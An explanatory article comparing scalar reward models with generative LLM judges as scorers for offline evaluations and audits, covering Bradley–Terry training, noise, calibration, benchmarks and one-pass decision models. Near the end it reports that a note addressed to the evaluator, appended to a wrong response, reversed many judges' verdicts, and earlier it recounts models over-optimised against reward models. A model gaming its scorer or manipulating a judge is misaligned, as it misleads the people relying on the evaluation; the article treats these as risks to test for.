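# Scalar reward models as scorers in offline batch evaluation

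## What reward models, judges and offline evaluations are

A scalar reward model is a language model with a changed output layer. It takes a prompt and a response and, instead of generating text, returns one number meant to reflect how good the response is. AI developers build these models to train chatbots and other assistants, but a finished reward model can also score responses that won't be used for training, many thousands at a time. Used this way, it replaces the usual tool of automated evaluation, the generative judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to write a verdict or grade on a response. Terms vary between papers. *RRC* (2026), for instance, calls scalar reward models "discriminative" and treats judges as "generative" reward models.

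### From a prompt to a line in a results table

Suppose a company has updated its assistant, and an outside evaluator wants to know whether the new version answers better than the old one. The evaluator assembles 2,000 prompts, runs both versions on each and saves the 4,000 responses. One prompt, an example from Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 2* of his course on training language models, asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The new version's response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The old version's response attributes the color to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff".

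A script wraps the prompt and the new response in the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. The reward model takes this text as input and returns a score of, say, 2.3. The old response to the same prompt gets 1.3. The margin is the difference between the two scores, 1.0, and the script records a win because the new response scored higher. After all 2,000 prompts, it has counted 1,160 wins, and the results table lists a 58% win rate for the new version against the old. Most readers of the table will never see the individual responses behind those wins, including the answer about the sky.

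The figures are illustrative, but Meta follows much the same procedure for its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a reward model scores the new version's response above the old version's, on prompts from user traffic held out from the training data.

If the script used a generative judge instead of the reward model, it would send both responses together with a set of instructions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints an influential early set from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. These instructions tell the judge to compare the responses impartially on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and not to favour the longer answer or the one shown first. The judge must then write a short explanation, followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. Choosing between two responses is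 called pairwise scoring. A judge can also do pointwise scoring, which means grading one response on its own, and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists labels, rankings and written rationales among the other possible outputs. The reward model in the example scored each response pointwise, and the two scores were then compared by subtraction.

Either way, this is offline batch evaluation. The responses have already been generated and stored, the scorer processes many at a time, and no user is waiting. Online evaluation observes live users instead. Nie and colleagues do both. In their online tests, they give the new model to a random group of users, typically 10% of traffic, keep the old model for a second group of the same size, and compare engagement over a week.

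An audit is a systematic evaluation of a model's behaviour whose result other people, such as regulators or customers, rely on. The calculations may be the same ones a developer uses to choose between two candidate versions. But the developer can see how the model performs after release and reverse a bad decision, while the audit's readers often have only the table of results.

### Preference data

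A reward model's standard of quality comes from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, and the prompt, chosen response and rejected response are saved as a record. In Lambert's lecture, the two answers about the sky form such a record, with the Rayleigh scattering answer as the chosen response. Some annotators also rate how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points. Developers commonly reduce this rating to a plain choice before training, so a near-tie and a strong preference are recorded the same way.

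Lambert's chapter on preference data cautions that "chosen" only means better than the alternative on the screen. Both responses may be wrong, or both may be fine. Preference records therefore don't show whether a response was good enough, which auditors often need to know.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, that the rankings used to train these models can come from people, from checks against a known answer or from language models acting as judges. An auditor who replaces a judge with a reward model may therefore still be relying indirectly on a judge's verdicts.

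Human labels are also imperfect because people disagree. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Although they trained their labellers carefully and monitored them throughout, the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a subset of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) put the accuracy ceiling at 60 to 70% for older preference test sets, including this one, because of such disagreement. A score learned from this kind of data reflects what a group of people would tend to pick, even though its members disagree.

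### The Bradley–Terry formula and its loss

To turn choices into scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden positive strength, p, and sets the probability that item 1 beats item 2 at p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). A neural network produces scores that can be negative, so Lambert writes each strength as e raised to a score r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first strength then leaves only the difference between the scores:

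P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r is the reward model's score. For the sky example the margin is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.368, the predicted preference is 1 / 1.368, or 73%, meaning that annotators should pick the higher-scoring response in about 73% of comparisons with this margin. The predicted preference is 50% for a margin of 0, 88% for a margin of 2, and 95% for a margin of 3. The formula does not guarantee that annotators choose at these rates. That depends on calibration, which is how closely a score, read as a probability, matches how often the judgement is right. Lambert calls Bradley–Terry a useful approximation.

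Training fits r to the preference data by maximum likelihood, which means making the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each record the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected response higher by 1. The correction is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, 27% in the first case and 73% in the second, so training corrects the model most on pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

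Both formulas use only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the scores of both sky answers would change neither the prediction nor the loss. This freedom, called the prompt offset, limits what an auditor can do with a single score. Zero has no natural meaning either. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

### What developers built reward models for

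Researchers originally built reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Researchers first used the method for games and robotics, and the OpenAI summarisation project did much to establish it for text. In that project, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

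Best-of-N selection is simpler and does not change the language model. Developers generate N responses to a prompt, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one. In data filtering, they also generate and score many responses, but they keep the ones that score well and train a model on them. Lambert calls this procedure rejection sampling.

In these jobs, a reward model mostly ranks responses to the same prompt, and a fair amount of error is tolerable. If best-of-N picks the second-best of sixteen answers, the user loses little. Errors matter more in an audit, particularly if they all run in one direction, because averaging over more prompts does not remove them from the reported rate.

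### A separate history of metrics

Meanwhile, other researchers had been building automatic scorers specifically for measurement. Early metrics, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, counted the words and phrases that a text shared with a human-written reference. Later ones were trained models that compared meaning, and by 2023 evaluators were prompting general language models to act as judges. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces this history alongside that of reward models and argues that the two communities have been solving the same problem with little contact.

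His evidence comes from the citations in up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025. He sorted the cited works by keywords in their titles and abstracts. Fewer than 10% of all citations went from one field to the other, while almost 40% of the citations in reward model papers went to other work on reward models. Keyword sorting is crude, but he found the same separation in the conferences and journals that each field cites.

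This neglect can lead to a worse choice of scorer. Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward model only with older metrics such as ROUGE. On summaries from their improved models, ROUGE agreed with labellers about half the time, no better than chance, while the reward model agreed 62% of the time. Gehrmann points out that they did not try the newer metrics that compare meaning. He ran such a test himself, on the hard translation questions of a reward model benchmark. A three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters picked the better Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did much worse on translations into English (59%, against 71% and 77% for GPT-4o), so the results support little more than checking for a specialised metric before using a general scorer.

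### Why replace a judge, and what could go wrong

The plainest reasons to use a reward model instead of a judge are cost and speed. A judge generates its verdict token by token, while a reward model reads the text once and returns a number. Judges also tend to need repeat calls. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of automated comparison between websites, runs the judge twice on each pair, swapping the order, because judges tend to favour one position. According to the paper, a reward model trained on enough examples from the same domain can be more accurate than an off-the-shelf judge and cheaper to run, but the judge needs no training data.

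LLM judges are also subject to sampling noise. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, with the degree of randomness set by a parameter called temperature, so the same judge can return different verdicts on the same pair. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of responses, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair disagreed with the majority for that pair, and setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it. A majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. At 11 runs each, the 2,000 comparisons in the example would take 22,000 judge calls. A reward model does no sampling, so it would need to score each of the 4,000 responses only once.

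That is probably close to a worst case, because Yagubyan chose pairs of nearly equal quality and both judges are now old. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5.4, repeated their own grades closely, with agreement of 0.886 to 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement with human raters, on a similar scale, was only 0.56 to 0.75. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, similarly concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate." So an auditor with a current judge gains less from removing the noise than the 13.6% suggests. The warning about bias applies fully to reward models, because rerunning a scorer that always returns the same number cannot reveal whether that number is wrong.

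Unlike a judge, a reward model also gives the auditor no written explanation of its score. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the opacity of a single score among the main weaknesses of scalar models. If the company disputes the verdict on the sky answer, a judge's record contains a stated reason, though it may not be reliable, while the reward model's record contains only the score of 2.3.

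Researchers already use reward models for both training and evaluation. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) lists them beside GPT-5 judges as tools for labelling training preferences and estimating win rates. Gehrmann thinks the two fields should share methods but keep their tools separate, and he cites Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Stiennon and colleagues had seen this happen in 2020. Light training against their reward model improved the summaries, but with further training people liked them less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

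Meta had the same problem in a live product. The twelfth version of its chat model had a reward model win rate of 70.7% on prompts from user traffic, where successful versions had stayed between 50 and 65%. Its win rate on prompts from internal testers was 43.7%. When the model reached users, the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9% and its breadth barely changed. Engagement is not the same as quality, but the team wanted to raise it, and the high win rate on user traffic had wrongly suggested an improvement. Nie and colleagues now try to keep the win rate below 65% and treat anything unusually high as a warning. They had trained the model against the same kind of score they used to evaluate it. An outside auditor can avoid this by choosing a scorer that wasn't used in the model's training, provided the developer discloses which scorers were.

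## How a scalar reward model and a generative judge each produce a score

In the sky example, the reward model gave the Rayleigh scattering answer a score of 2.3. A judge grading the same answer might write a few sentences and end with "8 out of 10". Both scorers are language models that process the answer in the same way but then produce the score differently.

### The scalar model: one pass and one multiplication

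The script puts the prompt and the answer into the chat template. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with an ID number. The sky answer comes to perhaps 60 tokens.

The model turns every token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and sends all 60 vectors through its layers together in what is called a forward pass. In nearly all current language models, each layer adds information to a token's vector from earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's vector reflects the whole exchange. The last token is usually the marker that closes the assistant's turn, and its vector after the final layer is the hidden state, h.

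An ordinary language model would now multiply h by a large matrix to get one number for each token in its vocabulary, and would convert those numbers into probabilities for the next token. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the matrix holds 524 million weights. The reward model has a single row of 4,096 weights, w, in its place:

r(x, y) = w · h + b

The dot means multiplying each number in h by the matching weight and adding the products. The constant b is often left out. Without it, if h were (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) and the weights w were (1.0, 0.5, 1.2), the score would be 0.5 − 0.6 + 2.4 = 2.3. Training usually adjusts the rest of the model along with w, so that h comes to contain the information needed to compute the score.

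### The judge: reading, then writing

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) splits a judge's input into an evaluation protocol, the original question and the responses to be graded. The protocol contains the task and the rubric. For the sky answer, it might ask for a 1 to 10 grade for accuracy and clarity. The judge writes a critique, then gives its judgment.

The judge processes all of this input in one forward pass, called prefill, as the scalar model does. During the next stage, decoding, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. Each new pass takes little computation because it reuses saved results from earlier passes, but it can't start until the previous one has finished. A critique of 200 tokens therefore takes about 200 passes in sequence.

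Scalar scoring needs only the prefill, which can save a lot of time. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared two 4-billion-parameter models on a laptop. The one that reasoned in writing took a median of 117 seconds per judgment, while the one that answered in a single pass took 0.7 seconds.

Once the judge has stopped writing, a script has to find the grade in the text. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, write the procedure in two steps:

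e ~ judge(x, y), then s = f(e)

Here e is the written evaluation, s is the score, and f is a fixed rule, such as "take the number after the word Score". The symbol ~ means "sampled from", so e can differ from run to run.

### A criterion in the weights or in the prompt

A scalar model has no separate input for instructions. Its standard of quality comes from the preference data and is stored in its weights. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often an assistant tells people with worrying symptoms to see a doctor. If the auditor typed this criterion into the prompt, the model would treat it as part of the user's message and score the response as a reply to it. The auditor would have to retrain the model or find one already trained for this purpose, whereas a judge would need only a new sentence in its protocol.

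That flexibility brings a risk, because the wording of the protocol affects the result. Hu and colleagues had one judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, grade the same benchmark responses under three sets of instructions. The judge either analysed and graded each response directly, wrote criteria for each response before grading it, or wrote one set of criteria from the prompt alone and applied it to every response. Accuracy was 76.7%, 78.8% and 79.8% respectively on RewardBench 2, and 79.8%, 81.5% and 83.0% on RM-Bench, another reward model benchmark, a difference of about three points on each. An auditor who adjusts the protocol after seeing the results could shift a finding by a similar amount, perhaps without meaning to, so it is safer to fix the protocol before scoring. A scalar model has no protocol to adjust, although the auditor could still try several reward models and report the most convenient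 one.

In the same comparison, using one set of criteria for all responses to a prompt, instead of a new set for each, added 0.3 points on a benchmark with two responses per prompt, 1.0 with four and 1.5 with six. Hu and colleagues infer that criteria written separately for each response hold the responses to different standards. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so the number of responses may not explain the whole pattern. A scalar model avoids this problem because it applies the same weights to every response.

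### Noise, missing grades, order and reasons

The inconsistent verdicts that Yagubyan counted arise during decoding. A scalar reward model has no decoding step, so on fixed software and hardware it gives the same input the same score each time, apart from small numerical differences.

A scalar model also always gives a grade. A judge can reach its token limit before grading, depart from the requested format or write two grades. Subramanian capped one small judge's reasoning at 4,000 tokens and had to force an answer for 26 to 63% of its verdicts. Developers who train judges try to prevent such failures. Hu and colleagues, for instance, give no reward during training for an evaluation in the wrong format. But an auditor who uses a judge still needs a rule for missing grades. If grades are missing mostly for long or difficult responses, dropping those responses will bias the reported rate.

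The order of the responses, which can sway a pairwise judge, has no effect on a scalar model that scores each one alone. (Some reward models do take both responses together, and order can affect them as well.)

The two kinds of scorer also differ in how finely they grade. A judge that grades from 1 to 10 will often give two responses the same score. Hu and colleagues allow half points, but found that with steps of 0.1 the scores often didn't match the evidence in the critique. A scalar reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, so a response that scores 2.31 beats one that scores 2.30 even if no reader could tell which is better.

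A judge's critique isn't necessarily the cause of its grade. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a hybrid model that writes a critique and then produces its score through a scalar output layer. Sampling eight critiques for each item and combining the scores raised average accuracy only from 68.5 to 68.8. They attribute the small gain to scores that barely varied even though the critiques changed a lot. In an ordinary judge the grade is part of the text, so the link is probably closer, but a plausible critique is still weak evidence that the grade is right.

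### Scalar models with other outputs

Some developers train on ratings instead of comparisons. In HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, people rated responses on five-level scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A regression head is the same linear layer trained to reproduce such ratings, typically by minimising the squared error:

loss = (r(x, y) − rating)²

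If a response's rating is 3 and the model returns 2.3, the squared-error loss is 0.49. If the model added 5 to every score, this loss would rise to 18.49, but the Bradley–Terry loss would not change. Training on ratings therefore removes the prompt offset, and a score of 3 is intended to mean the same thing for every prompt. How well this works depends on whether the annotators used the scale consistently, which is harder than picking the better of two responses.

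A reward model can also have several heads. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, has 19, for qualities such as correctness, truthfulness, safety and verbosity. A small additional network weights each quality based on the prompt, and the final score is roughly the weighted sum of the heads' scores. An auditor can then see, for example, that a new version of the model being evaluated lost points on truthfulness while gaining on style, which is more detail than a single number gives, though less than a written reason. Because the weights depend on the prompt, final scores for different prompts may reflect different mixtures of qualities.

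Other models score parts of a response. The forward pass computes a hidden state for every token, so applying the linear layer at more positions adds almost no computation. Process reward models apply it at the end of each step of a worked solution. If the scores for five steps are 0.98, 0.97, 0.31, 0.40 and 0.35, the solution probably went wrong at the third step. Developers often score the whole response by taking the lowest step score or the product of all the step scores. Some per-token models are trained only on whether the final answer was right. At each token, they estimate the chance that the solution will end correctly.

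Xu and colleagues report how such models do on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math scored 19.9 as a prompted judge, while a process reward model of the same family and size scored 73.5. Their own 8-billion-parameter judge, trained partly on step-by-step grading, scored 63.5. Most of the gap between the first two scores seems to come from training for the task rather than from whether the model writes text.

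### Reading and averaging a judge's grades

A judge can also produce a finer score if the software averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of sampling one. Suppose the model gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3. Sampling would return one of these grades at random, while the weighted average is 7.1 every time and reflects all three probabilities. If the judge writes a critique first, the average still varies between runs, because the probabilities depend on the sampled critique.

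A generative judge that skips the critique can score in one pass, like a scalar model, but still accepts a rubric. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) did this with two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. They gave each allowed answer a one-token code, ran a single forward pass, discarded the probabilities of all other tokens and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. The models typically placed more than 99% of their probability on the allowed codes, so little was discarded.

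On multiple-choice questions, Gemma gave its preferred answer an average probability of 93.6% but was right 72.8% of the time. Qwen was much better calibrated. An auditor who uses token probabilities to measure confidence has to check the calibration of the particular model.

The other approach is to sample several verdicts and combine them. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek built DeepSeek-GRM for this. The model writes principles suited to the prompt, such as factual accuracy or clarity, then critiques the responses and grades each one from 1 to 10. It repeats this with the responses in a shuffled order, and each response's final score is the sum of its grades. With 32 samples, the sum can range from 32 to 320, so ties become rarer. A scalar reward model can also score the critiques, so that only the grades from the better half count.

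For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary scalar model from the same base model, Google's Gemma-2-27B, on all the compatible training data. The scores are averages over four sets of reward model tests.

| Scorer | Verdicts sampled | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | none (one pass) | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 1 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 8 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 32 | 71.0 |
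| DeepSeek-GRM, better half of critiques | 8 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, better half of critiques | 32 | 72.8 |

With one sampled verdict, the generative model scored slightly lower than the scalar model. With eight, it scored higher, at 70.6, and increasing the number to 32 added only 0.4. Part of the gain from one sample to eight offsets a loss caused by sampling, since a single verdict scored 69.9 when the generative model always picked the most probable token.

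The two models also have opposite strengths, which the averages don't show. On questions with checkable answers, the scalar model scored 66.7, compared with 63.2 for DeepSeek-GRM at its best. On RMB, a broader benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the scalar model scored 57.9 and DeepSeek-GRM scored 70.3. These models are from early 2025, and current judges are far stronger. Averaging several verdicts still improves a generative judge's results, which isn't possible with a scalar model. In Hu and colleagues' tests of their own 4-billion-parameter judge, the average score was 77.4 with one verdict, 79.2 with two and 80.2 with four.

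### Decision models that answer in one pass

In September 2026, TypeSafe announced Jev, a model that takes a text and a question about it and returns probabilities without generating text. Many similar models followed within weeks. Their developers call them "System One" models, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) defines the category as architectures that map an input directly to a structured decision in one or a few forward passes, a definition broad enough to include reward models.

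Jev accepts three types of question: a choice among up to 255 options, a rating on a rubric of 2 to 10 described levels, and a yes or no. In one request, an auditor could ask whether the sky answer names a physical mechanism and how helpful it is on a five-level rubric. Jev would return the probability of yes for the first question. For the second, it would return a probability for each level and the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities.

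OpenAI sells a similar service, which it made generally available on October 22, 2026. Its developer guide, *Decisions*, lists the uses as checking conditions, selecting from fixed options and scoring text or images against a rubric. The service builds on the company's GPT-6 Luna model and is up to ten times faster than using Luna normally, according to *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison, who maintains software for using both services, gives an example in *Release* (2026). OpenAI's model returned a probability of 0.0 when asked whether a photo of two pelicans contained any mammals.

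For an audit, these models share features with both older kinds of scorer. The auditor states the criterion in words and can change it, as with a judge, but the models produce no explanation or sampled text to parse, as with a scalar model. Their output is the probability of an answer, whereas a Bradley–Terry score has no meaning by itself.

Deußer and colleagues ran the first large evaluation of Jev, sending it 346,009 requests on 37 public datasets. Jev did very well where the answer depends on the gist of a short text, such as identifying the sentiment of film reviews, where its accuracy was 96.5%. It also scored higher on 27 of the 37 datasets than Qwen3.8-27B, whose answers were read from the probabilities it assigned to the options. Grading the quality of generated text was one of Jev's weak areas.

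Jev's rubric grades were compared with human ratings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Jev reached 0.89 for how similar two sentences are and 0.85 for how positive a review is. On the responses in HelpSteer2, it reached 0.56 for verbosity, 0.40 for helpfulness, 0.37 for correctness and 0.28 for coherence. Its helpfulness grades were off by an average of 1.18 levels on a five-level scale. Jev agreed with human ratings more on verbosity than on correctness, but most audits need the opposite.

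Some of this weakness comes from the ratings. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) found that always guessing the most common helpfulness grade in the same dataset would be exactly right 42% of the time. Decision models were right 31 to 49% of the time, and Qwen3.8-27B was right 33% of the time even when it reasoned before answering. Subramanian found that six newer decision models had correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 with human helpfulness ratings, against 0.43 to 0.44 for the generative judges, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. So switching to a judge would not have solved the problem, but asking a narrower question might have. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) found that when sorting 2,250 responses to a test of excessive refusals into three classes, Jev agreed with the human labels 87.0% of the time and a prompted language model agreed 80.4% of the time.

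A model that scores in a single pass can't work out an answer first, which makes it less accurate when it has to check one. Subramanian tested this on JudgeBench, whose pairs contain one correct and one incorrect response to a difficult question. A 4-billion-parameter decision model chose correctly 68.3% of the time using a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A generative model of the same size did about as well when it answered at once, and reached 84.0% when it reasoned in writing first. When given a reference answer, written once per prompt by a stronger model, 11 of the 14 decision models tested reached 90 to 93%, level with the best reasoning judges. An ordinary scalar model also has only one pass, so it probably has the same difficulty with answers it would need to derive. However, simply giving it a reference answer won't work, because it has no instruction telling it what to do with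 one.

The probabilities are most useful for finding doubtful verdicts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when Jev's confidence was at least 90%, its verdicts were wrong 2.1% of the time on the original RewardBench and 6.5% of the time on JudgeBench, though the second figure comes from only 138 verdicts. An auditor could accept the confident verdicts and send the others to a stronger judge or to people.

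The probabilities are less reliable for estimating how often a problem occurs. Deußer and colleagues asked Jev many yes-or-no questions about each text, most of them about labels that rarely apply. The average probability of yes was 20.9%, while the true rate was 4.1%. Jev answers each question separately, without the information that only one or two of the 28 labels usually fit. An audit that checked every response for a long list of rare faults could overestimate how often each fault occurs in the same way.

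Decision models also share some of a generative judge's sensitivity to how the text is presented and what it contains. In Subramanian's comparison, swapping the order of two responses changed 8 to 13% of the strongest models' JudgeBench verdicts and 39% of a weaker model's. He also added a note addressed to the evaluator at the end of the incorrect response. This reversed at most 4.7% of the correct verdicts from five of the models, but 17 to 49% of those from the other nine, including 23% for Jev. The main generative judges changed at most 2.3%. Because the effect of such a note varies by model, the auditor has to test for it before scoring text from a system whose developer might gain from adding one.

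The hosted services also don't reproduce their answers exactly, even without deliberate sampling. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) sent 2,783 decisions to Jev again five days after the first run, and 96.3% of the answers matched. A provider can change a hosted model between runs, whereas an auditor who downloads a scalar model's weights can keep the same version for as long as the audit may need checking.

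## Choosing the scorer: accuracy by task and cost per verdict

An auditor can compare candidate scorers on a benchmark, a set of prompts and responses with settled labels for which response is better. A scorer's accuracy is the share of items on which it picks the response labelled as better. No type of scorer is the most accurate on every task, so the auditor needs results for the kind of task the audit covers.

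### Judges and reward models in 2026

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges and reward models on 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks, where guessing would be right half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 picked the better response 86.9% of the time, GPT-5.5 83.7%, and the best scalar model 78.1%. That model belongs to Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The developers trained the series with the Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million preference pairs, and reported in *Human-AI Curation Synergy* that it led seven reward model benchmarks.

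The series includes versions built on different base models, and which one is more accurate depends on the test. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces RM-Bench figures in which the 8B version built on Meta's Llama 3.1 averages 92.8 and the 8B version built on Alibaba's Qwen3 averages 82.6. But on the legal pairs, the Llama version scored 70.9%, seven points below the Qwen version. Language probably explains much of this reversal. When Huang and colleagues prompted 8B models from the same two families as judges, Qwen3 scored 75.7% and Llama 67.4%. A reward model seems to inherit its base model's command of a language, so good results in English are weak evidence about a batch in Chinese.

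Each reward model also scored two to four points higher than the prompted judge of the same family and size. Most of the judges that clearly beat the best reward model were much larger, which suggests that much of their lead comes from size and knowledge rather than from writing out a verdict.

Which model is more accurate also depends on the task, which the overall scores don't show. On tasks such as predicting a sentence or the outcome of a case, the Qwen-based reward model scored 79.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 73.0%. On recalling statutes and legal rules, GPT-5.5 scored 93.0% and the reward model 77.1%.

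Judges have a further advantage where a reference answer exists, since an ordinary scalar model can't use one. With a reference in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy rose to 91.8%. Accuracy for Qwen3-14B, a far smaller judge, rose from 77.8% to 86.1%, almost as high as Claude's without a reference. But when the task was to draft a legal document, references lowered the accuracy of two of the five judges tested, perhaps because a good draft can look quite different from the reference.

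The way the researchers built the pairs may somewhat favour judges. For tasks without a checkable answer, a language model first scored the candidate responses against a rubric, and the researchers kept only pairs where a human annotator agreed with the result. In a blind recheck of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with one another about 80% of the time, so a judge that scores 87% may have little measurable room to improve.

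### RewardBench 2, domain by domain

The most informative results for general English use come from RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues assembled 1,865 prompts in six domains, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In five domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones. The scorer earns a point if it ranks the right response first, so guessing would score 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has prompts with several correct answers. It uses a separate scoring rule that also checks whether the scorer gives equally good answers similar scores.

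The table gives results for the leading scalar model, the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, and for two prompted judges from 2025.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A factual error, often a small one | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Breaking a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
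| Maths | 183 | An incorrect answer | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 450 | Complying where the model should decline | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 495 | Answering a slightly different question | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 102 | An incorrect answer where several are correct | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 1,865 | | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

The average gives each domain equal weight, regardless of how many prompts it has. Skywork-Reward-V2's average is 4.6 points higher than Gemini's, but without Focus and Safety the two are nearly level, at 77.4 and 77.1. Focus matters little to most audits, since current assistants rarely answer the wrong question. Gemini leads by 12 points in maths, which is too large a gap to be put down to chance even with 183 prompts, but the four-point gap on precise instructions could easily be chance.

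These judges are old, but the scalar model's lead on this benchmark has lasted longer than their age would suggest. The best judge of any kind in the original results was LMUnit, a trained 72B model, at 82.1. Qwen3-Max, which Hu and colleagues tested the following year, scored below 80%. The order is different in the legal results, so the lead is probably specific to the kind of preference that RewardBench 2 measures.

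In the Safety domain, the right response always declines the request, at least in part, and the three wrong ones comply. A scorer that favoured every refusal would do very well, so the score of 96.7 is no evidence that the model can recognise an assistant that refuses too much. An auditor concerned about excessive refusals needs separate test pairs in which the helpful answer is the right one.

All of these scorers are poor at judging whether a response follows precise instructions. Malik and colleagues labelled that domain with short programs that check each response against the rule. An auditor checking the same thing can run such a program on the whole batch at almost no cost, instead of using a model that is wrong a third of the time. Some judges now run such programs themselves. The judge in *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) selects rubrics, references and code checkers to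 suit each prompt, and it outperformed ordinary prompted judges on reward benchmarks.

### Scorers trained for one question

A specialised scorer can outperform a much more capable general model on a narrow question. SEAHORSE is a collection of human ratings of summaries in several languages. Gehrmann gave general models the same instructions as the human raters and had them judge whether each summary in 7,793 of the test examples was attributable to (supported by) its source article. Their verdicts correlated with the human ratings at roughly 0.42 to 0.50. A metric that other researchers had trained on SEAHORSE ratings, using Google's older mT5-XXL model, reached 0.59.

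Part of the metric's lead may come from fitting the habits of these particular raters. Even so, more reasoning did not bring the judges up to the metric's level. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both with large reasoning budgets, agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while the human raters had agreed on 73%. Two judges can therefore agree closely while making the same errors, so a second judge cannot replace human labels.

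Creative writing gives a similar result. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected stories that Reddit users had written in response to shared prompts, and used upvotes to measure quality. They required at least ten upvotes per story and a 25% difference in upvotes within each pair. The winning story also had to be the later one, so that it hadn't had more time to gather votes. The winner was longer in 65% of pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length didn't predict the result. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

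An 8B Bradley–Terry model trained on these pairs agreed with the votes 78% of the time, as did a trained generative judge that output a single letter. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed 73% of the time. When Fein and colleagues trained judges to reason in writing before choosing, accuracy fell to 72%.

Data quality mattered more than quantity. Small reward models trained on a looser set of 395,000 pairs, which didn't require the winning story to be the later one, levelled off at 65% accuracy, well below what was possible with the cleaned set. An auditor who trains a scorer from user votes should expect to spend most of the effort cleaning those votes.

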